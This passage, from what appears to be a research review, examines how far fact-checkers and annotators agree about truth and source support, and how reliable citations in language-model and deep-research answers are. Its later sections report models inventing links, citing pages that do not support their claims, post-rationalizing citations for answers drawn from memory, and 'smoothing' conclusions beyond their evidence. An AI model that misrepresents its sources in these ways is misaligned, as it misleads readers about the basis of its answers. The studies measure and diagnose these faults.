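Allen and colleagues also tested whether ordinary people could do the fact-checkers' job. They had 1,128 Americans rate articles from the headline and opening sentences alone, without research, and averaged the ratings of small groups balanced between Democrats and Republicans. When people could see who had published the article, the average of eight ratings had a correlation of 0.58 with the fact-checkers' average, which was not significantly lower than the correlation of 0.62 between individual fact-checkers.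 With 22 ratings, the correlation with the fact-checkers' average rose to 0.66.

The comparison slightly favors the crowd, because an average of three fact-checkers is a more stable benchmark than any one of them. Individual laypeople also often got articles wrong. Crowds did worse on articles that had divided the fact-checkers. On those, a group of 26 rated a true article above an untrue one 74–78% of the time, compared with 90–92% on articles where the fact-checkers were unanimous. The same articles were difficult for professionals who had researched them and for laypeople who had not, which suggests that much of the difficulty lies in the articles.

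Community Notes, a feature of Twitter (now X), lets volunteers write notes judging whether posts are misleading or accurate. Pilarski, Solovev and Pröllochs (2023), in *Community Notes vs. Snoping*, compared these notes with replies that linked to a verdict by Snopes, PolitiFact or the website Truth or Fiction. Of more than 63,000 posts, only 581 had both a note and such a reply. The two verdicts matched for 80.2% of those 581.

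The 80.2% agreement is about what chance would produce, since two groups that say "misleading" this often would agree on roughly 80% of posts by chance. Volunteers, professionals or both judged only 117 of the 581 posts "not misleading", and they disagreed on about 115 of those, so they agreed that a post was accurate only about twice. Some disagreements may also have arisen because the linked verdict concerned a slightly different claim from the one in the post. The 80.2% is therefore equally weak evidence for and against the view that volunteers and professionals judge truth alike.

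### Why verdicts differ

Sometimes people disagree because a claim has more than one meaning. In a 2014 column, the politician Ben Carson wrote that "anyone" caught in voter fraud should be deported and lose their citizenship. Snopes and PolitiFact later checked the claim that Carson had said this about illegal immigrants. Snopes took "anyone" to refer to immigrants and rated the claim "Mostly True". PolitiFact pointed out that the word could include any American and rated the claim "Mostly False". This was the only contradiction Lee and colleagues found, and it would not have arisen if the claim had quoted the column word for word. The founding date of the University of Warsaw is ambiguous in the same way.

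People can also read a claim the same way but see different evidence. In one of Aslett and colleagues' experiments, participants searched Google before judging an article that said the US faced an "engineered famine" because of COVID lockdowns and vaccine mandates. Of the searches that included "engineered", 63% returned an unreliable news site, while none of the searches for "famine" without "engineered" did. Across five experiments, searching made people more likely to believe false articles, by about 6 to 11 percentage points. Rewording the claim in neutral terms might lead people to better pages, but comparing their evidence with each other is the surer remedy. A chatbot that copies a user's wording into its search could have the same problem.

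People may weigh the same evidence differently. In 2015 Jeb Bush, a former governor of Florida then running for president, said in an advertisement that under him "Florida led the nation in job creation". Gillin (2015), in *Bush says Florida created more jobs than any other state*, checked this claim for PolitiFact. Florida did add the most jobs between January 2000 and January 2007, 1.1 million compared with California's 1 million. But Bush had taken office in January 1999, and with that year included, California added more, 1.48 million compared with Florida's 1.33 million. Florida ranked fifth in percentage job growth over both periods.

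PolitiFact rated a campaign advertisement's claim about job growth in Florida "Half True". The Washington Post gave it Four Pinocchios, its rating for the worst falsehoods, and accused the campaign of inflating the statistics, according to a page by American Bridge, a Democratic campaign group. Both objected to how the campaign had chosen its figures, but PolitiFact gave it more credit for the part that was right. A more precise claim, that Florida added more jobs than any other state from January 2000 to January 2007, would remove the disagreement about the numbers, but people could still disagree about how misleading the advertisement was.

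Other verdicts differ because the facts have changed. A list of countries with same-sex marriage written in 2024 leaves out Thailand, whose law took effect in January 2025. Adding a date to the claim solves this. When the fact stays the same and only the evidence changes, readers need the date of the verdict instead. For example, Snopes and PolitiFact both checked a claim that the rapper DMX had taken a COVID-19 vaccine days before his heart attack. Snopes rated it "Unproven" on 9 April 2021, and PolitiFact rated it "False" three days later.

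A sentence can also sound factual but contain a value judgment. Lee and colleagues describe a 2015 study by Morgan Marietta and others, which found that fact-checkers agreed that climate change exists but disagreed about the consequences of the national debt. The size of the debt is on record, but whether it is dangerously large depends partly on forecasts and partly on how much one thinks today's taxpayers owe to those who will repay it. Splitting such a sentence would let people agree on the figure, but they would still disagree about values.

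Finally, people make mistakes. For example, Lim's draft on the reliability of fact-checkers gave the number of statements that both fact-checkers had checked as 65, 70 and 71 in different places. Counting again would correct a mistake like this, though no rewording would prevent it.

SimpleQA's rules exclude most ambiguous questions and all changing facts, so high agreement on its answers is only weak evidence of how much people would agree on the claims in an ordinary answer about politics or health.

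### Can fact-checking be objective?

Political scientists Joseph Uscinski and Ryden Butler (2013) argue in *The Epistemology of Fact Checking* that fact-checking has more fundamental problems than inconsistent ratings. They say fact-checkers assume that political facts are unambiguous, so a politician who contradicts those facts must be lying to some degree. They also object that fact-checkers have no systematic way of choosing statements, treat a statement containing several facts as if it contained one, and rate predictions and causal claims as though they could look up the answers.

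Some of these objections apply to PolitiFact's article on Bush. PolitiFact marked down a sentence about the number of jobs partly because governors have little influence on employment, although the sentence did not say outright that Bush had caused the growth. Predictions are also a problem. IVN recounts that PolitiFact gave a "Half True" rating in 2012 to Barack Obama's assurance that Americans could keep health insurance they liked. In 2013, after insurers had cancelled millions of policies, PolitiFact named the same promise its "Lie of the Year". IVN blames fact-checkers for being slow to see the truth, but in 2012 part of what they were rating had not happened yet.

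Fact-checkers have to choose which statements to check as well as judge whether they are true. Chuai, Zhao and colleagues (2023), in *Is Fact-Checking Politically Neutral?*, analysed 35,014 statements that PolitiFact and Snopes had checked. False statements were 88.1% more likely than true ones to mention Democrats, and 26.5% less likely to mention Republicans. These differences could come from the fact-checkers' choices or from the rumours in circulation, and we can't tell which from the verdicts alone. Even if every verdict were correct, readers could get a distorted picture of who is lying about whom.

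In *Revisiting the Epistemology of Fact-Checking*, the communication scholar Michelle Amazeen (2015) defends fact-checkers, arguing that many political claims can be checked against evidence. She adds that fact-checkers working separately reach consistent verdicts, which would be surprising if they were only expressing opinions. The American Press Institute's *Fact-checker agreement during U.S. presidential campaigns* supports this, reporting 95% to 100% agreement between the main fact-checkers on 150 claims from advertisements in the 2008 and 2012 campaigns. However, Amazeen's research treated all degrees of inaccuracy as the same, as Poynter points out, so it could not detect disagreements like the one about Bush.

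Uscinski replied in the same year that fact-checkers could also agree because they share political biases. This is a fair point, though Allen and colleagues' results are some evidence that bias isn't the whole explanation, because groups with equal numbers of Democrats and Republicans gave similar ratings. But Republicans agreed with the fact-checkers less than Democrats did, and headlines that look implausible might mislead both parties and the fact-checkers.

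Graves (2017), in *Anatomy of a Fact Check*, offers another answer to the critics, based on working with a national fact-checking organisation. Graves describes objectivity as something fact-checkers practise in how they gather and test evidence. Objectivity in this sense does not require every fact to be unambiguous, and readers can inspect the reasons for a rating even when they reject the rating itself.

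Uscinski and Butler are most persuasive about predictions, causes and statements that combine several claims. They are much less persuasive about single claims on matters of record, such as whether Congress raised its own pay. FActScore and similar methods address one of their objections by splitting answers into separate claims, but splitting doesn't make a claim about what caused a recession any easier to check.

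### When equals disagree

A question can have a true answer even when people disagree about it. DMX either had taken a vaccine or had not, whatever anyone concluded. When fact-checkers disagree, one may still have a better answer than the others, because they may have had better evidence or reasoned better from it.

Philosophers have asked what people should believe after learning that they disagree with someone just as well informed and just as good at judging such questions. David Christensen (2007), in *Epistemology of Disagreement*, imagines two friends splitting a restaurant bill in their heads. One is confident that each person owes $43, and the other that each owes $45. They have been right equally often in the past. Christensen argues that each should become much less confident, because each has as much reason to suspect their own arithmetic as their friend's. They can still find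 the correct amount with a calculator.

Thomas Kelly (2005), in *The Epistemic Significance of Disagreement*, argues that someone who has reasoned correctly from the evidence can keep their view when another person disagrees, because the other person's mistake does not change what the evidence supports. Kelly adds that whether anyone disagrees can be an accident. A tyrant could make a belief unanimous by killing everyone who doubted it, but this would not make the arguments for it any better. The usual reply is that the person who made the mistake feels just as sure of having reasoned correctly, so nobody can safely follow the advice to stick to their view if they are right.

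Many disagreements between fact-checkers do not raise this question. In the Carson case, Snopes and PolitiFact interpreted "anyone" differently, so they were not judging the same claim. In the DMX case, PolitiFact had three more days of evidence, so an earlier "Unproven" rating gave it no reason to doubt its verdict. The question does arise when competent people share their evidence about an article and still disagree, as Allen and colleagues' fact-checkers did in their first batch. On Christensen's view, an answer key should assign lower confidence to the labels for such articles. On Kelly's view, it may keep a firm label if the evidence supports one, but someone still has to work out which label the evidence supports.

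## Whether people agree more about support than about truth

The case for attribution depends on support being easier for people to judge than truth. If it is, people should also agree about support more often, because two people who check a cited page read the same text, while fact-checkers sometimes find different evidence. In practice, agreement about support is sometimes high and sometimes only about as high as fact-checkers' agreement on whether whole news articles are true.

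### Annotators who train together

Rashkin and colleagues, who devised the "according to" test, report the highest agreement. When their annotators judged whether a source supported a text, Krippendorff's alpha was 0.69 for news summaries, 0.74 for descriptions of tables, and 0.76 and 0.79 for two sets of conversational answers. Any two annotators gave the same label about 90% of the time.

The annotators were nine paid, full-time workers in Hyderabad, India, who trained specifically for this task. In a pilot of 50 to 100 items, they had to write down a reason for every rating. The researchers explained common errors to them and revised the instructions. They then inspected more ratings, ruled on cases the annotators had found difficult, and added the recurring ones to the guidelines. Annotators took over six minutes per conversational answer in the pilot, including writing their reasons,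 and 73 seconds by the end.

Training like this should make people more consistent, but some of the consistency may come from learning the same project-specific conventions. To compare the team with outsiders, two researchers labelled 50 summaries and 50 conversational answers themselves, first separately and then together to reach a consensus. The annotators' alpha with this consensus was 0.61 for summaries and 0.54 for conversational answers, so they agreed more with each other than with the researchers.

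The annotators were usually more lenient than the experts. In one example, a user asked about a charity that the musician John Mayer works for, and the answer named a fund he created in 2002. The annotators accepted the answer, but the experts rejected it, apparently because the fund's creator appears in the source only as "mayer". The annotators were arguably right, since the same passage later mentions auctions of "exclusive john mayer items".

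Annotators and experts disagreed even more about whether they could understand a summary before seeing its source, with an alpha of −0.04, which is no better than chance. People have to decide what a claim means before they can judge whether a page supports it. Annotators saw the source only after calling the text interpretable, and they could set an item aside if its source required expert knowledge. The high agreement on support was therefore measured without some of the hardest cases.

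### Different labels for the same section

People with less training agree less, even about short passages. *Evidence-based Verification for Real World Information Needs* (Thorne, Glockner and colleagues, 2021) presented an early version of the fact-checking set AmbiFC. Crowd workers took yes-or-no questions that people had typed into a search engine and rewrote them as claims, such as "Sweet Italian sausage is the same as mild."

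Other workers then read the relevant Wikipedia article in pieces of fewer than 20 sentences. They decided whether each piece supported the claim, refuted it or was neutral, without using outside knowledge. Two people read every piece, and three more read it if the first readers found evidence. The 2021 version gives these counts:

| Labels from people reading the same text | Number of cases |
|---|---|
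| All the same | 63,201 |
| Split between supported and neutral | 20,366 |
| Split between refuted and neutral | 10,778 |
| Split between supported and refuted | 6,248 |

Most of the disagreements were about whether the text contained enough information to settle the claim, not whether it supported or contradicted the claim. Still, 6,248 direct conflicts is a lot for people reading the same few sentences. The number of unanimous cases also overstates how much the readers agreed, because a piece needed only two matching labels if neither reader found evidence in it. Fleiss' kappa, a version of kappa for more than two raters, was only 0.36, though it was 0.52 for article introductions, where relevant information is easier to find.

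Carelessness probably explains only a little of this. Workers had to pass a quiz. The researchers also reviewed each worker's first 100 tasks and thousands of later ones, and found that about 3% broke the guidelines. Haste may have played a part, since the median time was 23 seconds per paragraph.

Many of the texts also contained mixed evidence. Of the sections labelled as refuting a claim, 23% included at least one sentence that workers marked as supporting it. For 15% of claims, one section of the article supported the claim and another refuted it. For example, the claim that the legal drinking age is 18 is true in the UK but false in the US, so choosing a source that covers both countries does not settle it.

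### Checking the labels again

Researchers score verifiers against judgments of support, so they have a reason to check those judgments for mistakes. In *Verifying the Verifiers*, Seo, Han and colleagues (2025) examined 1,749 items from 14 benchmarks, each with a document, a statement and a label for whether the document supported the statement. Four language models judged every item, and another model checked their reasoning. If a model disagreed with the label and its reasoning passed the checks, two of the researchers read the item.

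This left 344 items for people to read, at about four minutes each. The researchers concluded that 117 items, or 6.7% of the original 1,749, had the wrong label and that another 159 (9.1%) were ambiguous. In the other 68 cases, the model was wrong. The two readers initially agreed on only 52.4% of the items, but this rate isn't typical because they saw only items for which a model had generated a plausible argument against the label.

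Seo and colleagues then corrected the wrong labels, removed the ambiguous items and scored nine verifiers again. MiniCheck, a small model built for this task, fell from second to fifth as three larger general-purpose models overtook it. By the researchers' standard, the original labels had inflated MiniCheck's ranking.

Their procedure may have contributed to this result. The readers saw a model's reasoning before deciding, and a label could change only if a general-purpose model had produced an argument against it. This could favour other models with similar reasoning. Seo and colleagues did not rank the four models used to help find the errors, which reduces the problem but may not remove it.

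The error rates are also uncertain. The researchers would have missed any mistake that all four models shared with the original annotators. They had started by removing about 42% of the statements, such as "This is not considered overpopulation," because a model considered them too vague or otherwise impossible to verify. The share of unclear statements in the original benchmarks is therefore far higher than 9.1%.

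The corrections mostly made the labels more lenient. The number of items labelled unsupported fell from 869 to 693, while the number labelled supported rose from 872 to 897. In Rashkin and colleagues' study, by contrast, the researchers were stricter than the annotators. The experts in these two studies seem to apply different standards for how much a reader may infer.

### What makes support hard to judge

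Seo and colleagues sorted the ambiguous items into four main kinds. An item can be ambiguous in several ways, so they counted only its main ambiguity. The four kinds did not cover 2.5% of the items.

| Kind of ambiguity | Share | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Contextual | 37.7% | The statement gives a person's full name, but the document gives only part of it. |
| Linguistic | 29.6% | The statement says that a betting company apologised for a tweet. The document quotes the company as saying, "It was a joke, and no offense was meant." |
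| Knowledge | 20.1% | The statement says that the Araona language has the Spanish "ñ". The document lists the phonetic symbol for that sound. |
| Numerical | 10.1% | The statement says 1,000, but the document says 1,000.3. |

The Araona example is easy for a linguist, who knows what the symbol means, but another careful reader might find no mention of "ñ". Allowing only what the document states would exclude many obvious inferences. But if readers can use everything they know, they may end up partly judging truth, because, like the medical experts in Aroyo and Welty's study, they may accept a claim they know to be true even if the document adds little.

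Claims that require several steps of inference give readers more chances to disagree. Suppose a page says only that the University of Warsaw celebrated its 200th anniversary in 2016. To conclude that the university was founded in 1816, a reader has to subtract 200 from 2016 and then make the uncertain assumption that the anniversary marked the founding decree rather than the opening.

Such doubts can add up quickly. Suppose that 90% of readers accept any one uncertain step, and that accepting one step doesn't change their chance of accepting another. For a claim with one uncertain step, two randomly chosen readers will give the same verdict 82% of the time (0.9² + 0.1²). With three such steps, about 73% of readers will accept all of them (0.9³), and two readers will give the same verdict about 60% of the time.

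Whether rounding matters depends on what the number is for. "1,000" is a fair report of an average of 1,000.3 visitors per day, but the same rounding may not be precise enough for a laboratory measurement. Rashkin and colleagues told their annotators to reject an answer if it changed even slight details from the source. Seo and colleagues counted a rounded number as ambiguous when the context did not seem to require an exact figure. Both rules are reasonable, and two people following different ones would disagree even if both read the source correctly.

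Small words can cause the same trouble. One of Thorne and colleagues' claims is that a computer can beat a human at poker. An article might say that a new program "could" beat professional players. That supports the claim if "could" describes what the program did in a tournament, but not if it describes what the program's makers hope for. A chatbot makes a similar change when it turns "this drug could prevent strokes" into "this drug can prevent strokes". Some readers will accept this as a paraphrase, while others will see a tentative finding turned into a firm one.

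Better writing would prevent some of these disagreements. A chatbot can keep the source's "could", copy the exact number, show its arithmetic, and use a person's full name only if the source identifies the person clearly. But someone must still decide how much background knowledge a reader may use.

### Comparing support with truth

Even the same two people can vary in how much they agree about support. Amatya and colleagues compared five methods of training for factuality, and two members of their team independently labeled 300 claims from model answers. For each claim, the two saw up to ten web search results and, if the claim came from a biography, up to ten passages from the person's Wikipedia article. They were to use only this evidence, and could answer that it did not settle the claim. Both judged that 24 of the 300 were not claims at all.

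They agreed on 78% of claims when they used the web results (kappa 0.50) and 82% when they used the Wikipedia passages (kappa 0.64), if unsettled claims are counted as unsupported. The web figure also covers claims from other kinds of answers, so the sources may not explain the whole difference. The sample was also harder than usual because VeriScore had rejected half of its claims.

Across these studies, kappa or alpha for support ranges from 0.36 to 0.79. For truth, it was 0.38 among the fact-checkers who rated whole articles for Allen and colleagues, and 0.52 in Lim's draft on political statements. These numbers can't simply be ranked, so they don't establish that people agree even slightly more about support than about truth.

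One reason is that the raters chose from different labels. Rashkin and colleagues' annotators only had to say whether a source fully supported a text, while Thorne and colleagues' workers also had to separate refuted claims from neutral ones. If those workers had chosen only between "supported" and "not supported", their 10,778 splits between refuted and neutral would have counted as agreement. Allen and colleagues' fact-checkers had to choose one of four labels for a whole article.

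Alpha also depends on how often each label is used. In Rashkin and colleagues' study, pairs of annotators agreed 89% of the time on both news summaries and one set of conversational answers, but alpha was 0.69 for the summaries and 0.76 for the answers. A larger share of the summaries were supported, so annotators would have agreed on them more often by chance.

Training also differed greatly. The Hyderabad annotators worked from one set of detailed guidelines, while Lim compared organisations that used different rating scales. Fact-checkers who spent weeks practising with the same guidelines might also agree more. When Rashkin and colleagues compared their annotators with people outside the team, agreement was 0.54 and 0.61, not far above the 0.52 for political statements.

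These figures neither establish nor refute that people agree more about support than about truth. Giving everyone the same document removes one cause of disagreement, which is that people find different evidence. It may also save a lot of time, even if agreement is no higher. Thorne and colleagues' results suggest that the remaining disagreement comes mostly from doubt about whether the text contains enough information.

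A fair test would have several people judge both the truth and the support of the same claims. ExpertQA collected both judgments, but from only one expert per answer, so its ratings can't show how much experts agree on either.

To settle the matter, researchers could take a random sample of cited claims from ordinary chatbot answers, including answers about medicine and politics. The same panel would judge every claim in three ways:

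1. Does the cited page support the claim?
2. Is the claim true, judging from a folder of evidence that everyone receives?
3. Is the claim true, judging from whatever each person can find?

The panel would need the same amount of training for each question and the same three answer choices (yes, no and can't tell). Someone who has just judged a claim true may see support for it in the cited page that isn't there, so the researchers should vary the order of the questions and leave a few weeks between them. They should also report raw agreement and label frequencies along with kappa, since many more claims may be true than supported.

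If people agreed most on the first question, that would be good evidence for the assumption behind attribution. If they agreed equally on the first two and less on the third, the higher agreement would come from reading the same evidence, not from asking about support. Researchers who test factuality could then raise agreement just as much by giving all their annotators the same evidence.

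## How well the citations that models give hold up

Suppose a chatbot writes that Alexander I founded the University of Warsaw in 1816 and cites the university's history page. A reader can ask five questions about this citation:

1. Does the page exist?
2. Is it about the University of Warsaw?
3. Does it support the claim?
4. Did the model use the page to write its answer, or did it recall the date and find the page afterwards?
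5. Does the answer fairly represent the rest of the evidence, such as another cited page that gives 1818?

Leading models usually cite sources that exist and are on topic, but those sources support the models' claims much less often. Researchers have only recently begun to measure whether models actually use the sources they cite and whether they cite them fairly. Most of this research relied on a language model to judge the citations, and these judges make mistakes, so small differences between systems mean little.

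### Links to pages that never existed

In *Detecting and Correcting Reference Hallucinations in Commercial LLMs and Deep Research Agents*, Rao, Wong and Callison-Burch (2026) tested whether cited links work. If a link failed, they looked for the page in the Wayback Machine, an archive of old web pages. They counted the link as stale if the archive had a copy and as hallucinated if it did not. Across ten models and agents, 5–18% of links failed and 3–13% were counted as hallucinated.

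Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro Deep Research had the worst results. It cited 113 links per question, and about 13% of them were hallucinated. OpenAI's deep research agent cited 41 links per question and hallucinated 3.5% of them, and most of its dead links were to pages that had once existed. Failure rates also varied by subject. When Claude Sonnet 4.5 answered the experts' questions in ExpertQA, 4% of its links failed in mathematics and 17% in healthcare and medicine.

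It is doubtful that Rao and colleagues' hallucination rates are lower bounds, as they claim. The archive does not cover the whole web, so a real page that it never copied would count as hallucinated. They left out pages that blocked their program, some of which might have been fake, but they found with a real browser that 99.7% of those pages were live.

Dead links are also the easiest fault to fix. Rao and colleagues gave three models a tool that checks links and let them replace any that failed. The share of broken links fell from 16.0% to 0.6% for GPT-5.1, from 6.1% to 0.1% for Gemini 2.5 Pro and from 4.9% to 0.8% for Claude Sonnet 4.5. The tool could not classify another 10–20% of links, mostly because of paywalls and blocks on automated visits, but most of those links probably worked. A smaller model, GPT-5 nano, did worse because it kept proposing links that the tool had already flagged.

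### Working links that do not support the claim

A working link can lead to a page that doesn't support the claim. *Cited but Not Verified* (Onweller, Lumer and colleagues, May 2026), a paper from the accounting firm PwC, tested 14 models by having them search the web and write reports with citations. A program paired each sentence with its citation and fetched the cited page. A language model then judged whether the page was on the same topic as the sentence and whether it supported the sentence's facts. The table shows seven of the models.

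| Model | Link works | Page is on topic | Page supports the claim |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 98.7% | 95.7% | 76.8% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 98.9% | 91.1% | 68.9% |
| GPT-5.2 | 98.3% | 92.3% | 58.8% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 94.1% | 80.7% | 48.5% |
| GPT-5.4 | 100.0% | 93.7% | 47.7% |
| GPT-5 Mini | 99.3% | 87.4% | 38.9% |
| OSS-120B | 83.9% | 68.7% | 24.4% |

For the eleven commercial models, at least 94% of links worked and more than 80% of the linked pages were on topic, but the pages supported the claims citing them only 39% to 77% of the time. The three open-source models often failed to produce a report with citations. Onweller and colleagues describe a set of 130 research questions, but all their success rates are multiples of one-thirtieth, which suggests that they tested each model on only 30. If so, the results for Pixtral Large, which succeeded 16.7% of the time, come from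 five reports.

They also varied how many times two of the models could use their tools, from 2 calls to 150. Links kept working and pages stayed on topic, but support fell:

| Limit on tool calls | GPT-5.4 | Claude Opus 4.6 |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 78.6% | 80.0% |
| 10 | 45.9% | 74.4% |
| 50 | 38.0% | 61.2% |
| 100 | 37.2% | 58.7% |
| 150 | 16.7% | 57.9% |

The average fall is 42 percentage points, but the two models differ too much for the average to describe either. Onweller and colleagues suggest that models mix up facts when they have to combine many sources. Reports based on more searching may also contain more sentences without their own citation, which this scoring method penalises.

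*Who is the Agent to Blame?* (Hirsch, Wan and colleagues, 2026) gives some support to the first explanation. It studies how deep research systems pass information between agents. In these systems, some agents search and summarise pages, others combine the summaries into notes, and an orchestrator writes the report. The study compared each agent's sentences with the material that agent had received. It counted a mistake if the material did not support the sentence or if the sentence lacked a citation it should have carried over.

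Agents that summarised one document at a time made mistakes in 1–15% of sentences, but an agent in Nvidia's AI-Q that summarised all the results of a search together made mistakes in 62%. The orchestrator introduced 85% of the errors in AI-Q's final reports. About 31% of the orchestrator's errors were statements that its material did not support, and the rest were citation mistakes, such as leaving out the source of a supported statement. Some badly cited claims in these reports may therefore be true, and the system may already have found good sources for them.

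Hirsch and colleagues then told the orchestrator not to use uncited information and gave it original excerpts instead of another agent's notes. Citation recall, the share of sentences fully supported by their citations, rose by about five percentage points. Their method of checking citations is fairly reliable but not exact, since it matched human verdicts on 76% of 50 sentences.

### Why another benchmark reports higher scores

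*DeepResearch Bench* (Du, Xu and colleagues, 2025) also tested whether cited pages support claims, using 100 research tasks written by experts. Thirteen of the 16 systems scored between 78% and 94%. The other three, all search models from Perplexity, scored 39%, 49% and 74%. Onweller and colleagues reported much lower scores, even though they took some of their questions from this benchmark.

Much of the gap may come from how the two methods pair claims with citations. Suppose a chatbot writes, "Warsaw is the capital of Poland. It has several universities. Alexander I founded the University of Warsaw in 1816," and cites the university's history page only at the end. Onweller and colleagues apply a citation to all the uncited sentences before it. This makes three pairs, so the score is 33% if the page supports only the last sentence. In DeepResearch Bench, a language model picks out the statements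 and the links cited for them. If it pairs only the last sentence with the page, the score is 100%.

Onweller and colleagues give a claim zero if the page contradicts it, doesn't mention it or leaves it uncertain. Du and colleagues also require enough evidence on the page, so this rule alone does not explain the gap. But the rule makes the difference in pairing matter more, because pairing a page with sentences it was never meant to support produces many more claims that the page does not mention. Broken links can explain little of the gap, because few of the commercial models' links failed.

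The scores may also differ in how they weigh long reports. *How Far Are We from Genuinely Useful Deep Research Agents?* (2025) gives the formula for DeepResearch Bench's citation accuracy:

citation accuracy = average over all tasks of (supported pairs / all pairs)

Citation accuracy is the average of each report's percentage of good citations. If one report has two citations, both good, and another has 100, of which 50 are good, citation accuracy is 75%, although only 51% of the 102 citations are good. A system that does worse in reports with many citations therefore scores higher than it would if all its citations were pooled.

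The two studies also used different models, prompts and judges, so the scores do not show that citations got worse between 2025 and 2026. DeepResearch Bench's score suggests how often a page supports the statement that a judge thinks it was cited for, while Onweller and colleagues' score suggests how often a page supports everything a reader might take the citation to cover. Both matter because a reader can't always tell which sentences a citation covers.

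### News answers judged by journalists

For *News Integrity in AI Assistants*, the European Broadcasting Union, an association of public broadcasters, used journalists instead of a language model as judges. Journalists from 22 broadcasters in 18 countries rated more than 3,000 answers from ChatGPT, Copilot, Gemini and Perplexity to questions about the news. They rated sourcing separately from accuracy, and also rated context and whether the answer distinguished opinion from fact.

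According to EBU's *Largest study of its kind shows AI assistants misrepresent news content* (2025), 45% of answers had at least one significant problem, 31% had serious sourcing problems and 20% had major accuracy problems. At least 11% of answers must therefore have had a serious sourcing problem but no major accuracy problem, and at least 6% must have had both, since 31% and 20% add up to 6 points more than 45%. Gemini did worst, with significant problems in 76% of its answers.

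Broadcasters compete with chatbots for audiences, which gives them an interest in the result. The assistants have also changed since 2025.

### Did the model use the page?

A model can cite a page that supports a claim but had no influence on it. For example, a model that learned in training that Berlin is the capital of Germany can write "Berlin" from memory and then cite a page that supports the answer. *Correctness is not Faithfulness in RAG Attributions* (Wallat, Heuss and colleagues, 2024) calls this post-rationalization. It defines a citation as faithful only if the model received the document, the document supports the statement and the document causally affected the statement.

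A faithful citation and a post-rationalized one can look identical, so Wallat and colleagues devised a planting test:

1. The model answers a question from five Wikipedia passages and cites them.
2. The researchers copy a short phrase from the answer, such as "Emperor penguin", and add it to the end of another passage without any context that would make it evidence.
3. The model answers again, and the researchers check whether it now cites the altered passage for that phrase.

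If the model chooses citations by matching words, a stray phrase may be enough to make it cite a passage. This should not happen if it chooses them by meaning.

Wallat and colleagues tested Command R+, a Cohere model built to answer with citations. When they added a phrase to a randomly chosen passage, the model cited that passage 12% of the time. The rate rose to 55% for passages it had already cited for something else and 57% for relevant passages it had not cited. They report this as up to 57% of citations lacking faithfulness, but the test measured how often the model cited a passage after a phrase was planted in it, not how many of its ordinary citations were post-rationalized.

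Khan and Bhuyan (2026), in *Attributable Post-Rationalization in RAG Citations*, a September 2026 study, add a control to this test. A model might have cited the altered passage even without the planted phrase, so they measure:

attributable rate = share citing the passage with the phrase − share citing it without the phrase

The control matters most for passages that the model has already cited for another sentence. The researchers chose passages that the model had cited, so the citation rate without the planted phrase is 100%. With the phrase, the rate is 79–90%, counting any citation of the passage, which would look alarming without the control.

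For relevant passages that the model had not cited, the control rate is essentially zero by design. Removing the phrase restores the original text, so the model gives its original answer, which did not cite the passage for that claim. The control therefore can't explain why Khan and Bhuyan found much less post-rationalization than Wallat and colleagues did for such passages.

The researchers tested a smaller model, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, and found rates of 14.0% and 14.8% on two sets of questions based on Wikipedia. The rate was 9.1% on a third set and 2.9% on questions based on other web pages. In one example, the model correctly said that Heath Ledger played the Joker in *The Dark Knight* and cited an article about Ledger. After the researchers added "Heath Ledger plays the" to a plot summary of a Batman television episode, the model cited the summary instead.

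The citation instructions may explain part of the difference from the 57%. Khan and Bhuyan allowed exactly one citation per sentence, so their model had to drop the original passage to cite the altered one. Command R+ could cite several passages for the same phrase, so it could add the altered passage and keep the original. Khan and Bhuyan also counted answers whether or not they repeated the planted phrase, while Wallat and colleagues' 12% covers only answers that did, as their other rates probably do. The models and phrase lengths also differed.

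Citing the altered passage could also be a clumsy attempt to follow the prompt, which told the model to use only the passages. After planting, the altered passage does contain some words of the claim. Khan and Bhuyan acknowledge this possibility but did not check by hand how often it applies.

### Rewarding correct answers

Developers now train search agents with reinforcement learning that rewards them when the final answer matches an answer key. Learning to find answers in sources might also make an agent cite them more faithfully. Khan and Bhuyan compared three such agents with Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, the model all three were trained from. The table shows how often each followed the planted phrase.

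| Questions | Original model | Search-R1 | ReSearch | R-Search |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Natural Questions | 14.0% | 12.8% | 14.1% | 14.7% |
| QAMPARI | 9.1% | 13.4% | 7.5% | 12.2% |
| HAGRID | 14.8% | 13.8% | 13.6% | 18.6% |
| RAGTruth | 2.9% | 4.1% | 3.6% | 5.9% |

No agent was significantly more faithful than the original model. The only significant difference was that R-Search was less faithful on RAGTruth. The study was probably large enough to detect a change of about seven percentage points, but it could have missed a smaller one.

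This makes sense because the reward is the same whichever passage the agent cites. But the agents had learned to search over several steps, and the researchers turned searching off so that every model saw the same passages. Search-R1 declined to answer 52% of the QAMPARI questions, perhaps because it would normally have searched again. The results do not rule out an effect when agents choose their own sources. They also don't cover training that rewards citations directly, as DR Tulu's does. Khan and Bhuyan propose going further by penalising an agent during training whenever its citation follows a planted phrase.

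### Whether readers need faithful citations

A reader who only wants to check a claim does not need a faithful citation, meaning one to a source the model actually used. If the history page gives the date as 1816, it supports the claim whether the model copied the date from the page or remembered it and then looked for a page that agreed. Wallat and colleagues consider systems that add citations after writing unfaithful by design, but those citations can still support the claims.

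Faithfulness matters more to readers who do not check citations. They may take a citation as a sign that the model read the page and based its answer on it, even if the model answered from memory. Suppose a medical guideline has just lowered the recommended dose of a drug. A model that relies on the guideline will give the new dose, while one that relies on memory may give the old dose and cite the new guideline. Readers who open the guideline will notice the mistake, but others will have no warning.

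Wallat and colleagues argue that whether the model actually relied on a cited document matters more in medicine and law, where a document can be so complex that even a careful reader struggles to tell whether it supports the answer. Developers also need to know where a false claim came from, because improving the search can help if the source was a bad page but not if it was the model's memory.

A model that searches for a page to support its answer may also leave out pages that contradict it. A reader who opens the citation will find support for the claim and have no reason to suspect that anything is missing. Faithfulness alone doesn't prevent this, because a model can base its answer on one page and leave out the others. Readers therefore need to know how well the answer represents the rest of the evidence.

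### Conclusions stronger than their sources

*Quantifying Claim Smoothing by LLM Research Agents* (Singha Roy, Wadhwa and Durrett, October 2026) describes a problem it calls smoothing. A conclusion is smoothed if it combines several pieces of evidence, some of which support at least part of it, but is stronger or broader as a whole than the evidence warrants. For instance, one research report claimed that a method for institutions to train a model without sharing their data "fundamentally resolves" the problem of differences between their data while "strictly preserving" privacy. The report's sources found that the method reduces both the data and privacy problems without solving either.

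Their measure, SmoothScore, works in five steps:

1. A language model extracts the report's main conclusions, usually four to eight, keeping every hedge and condition.
2. One agent searches the full text of every cited document for evidence that supports each conclusion. Another searches the same documents for evidence that contradicts or limits it.
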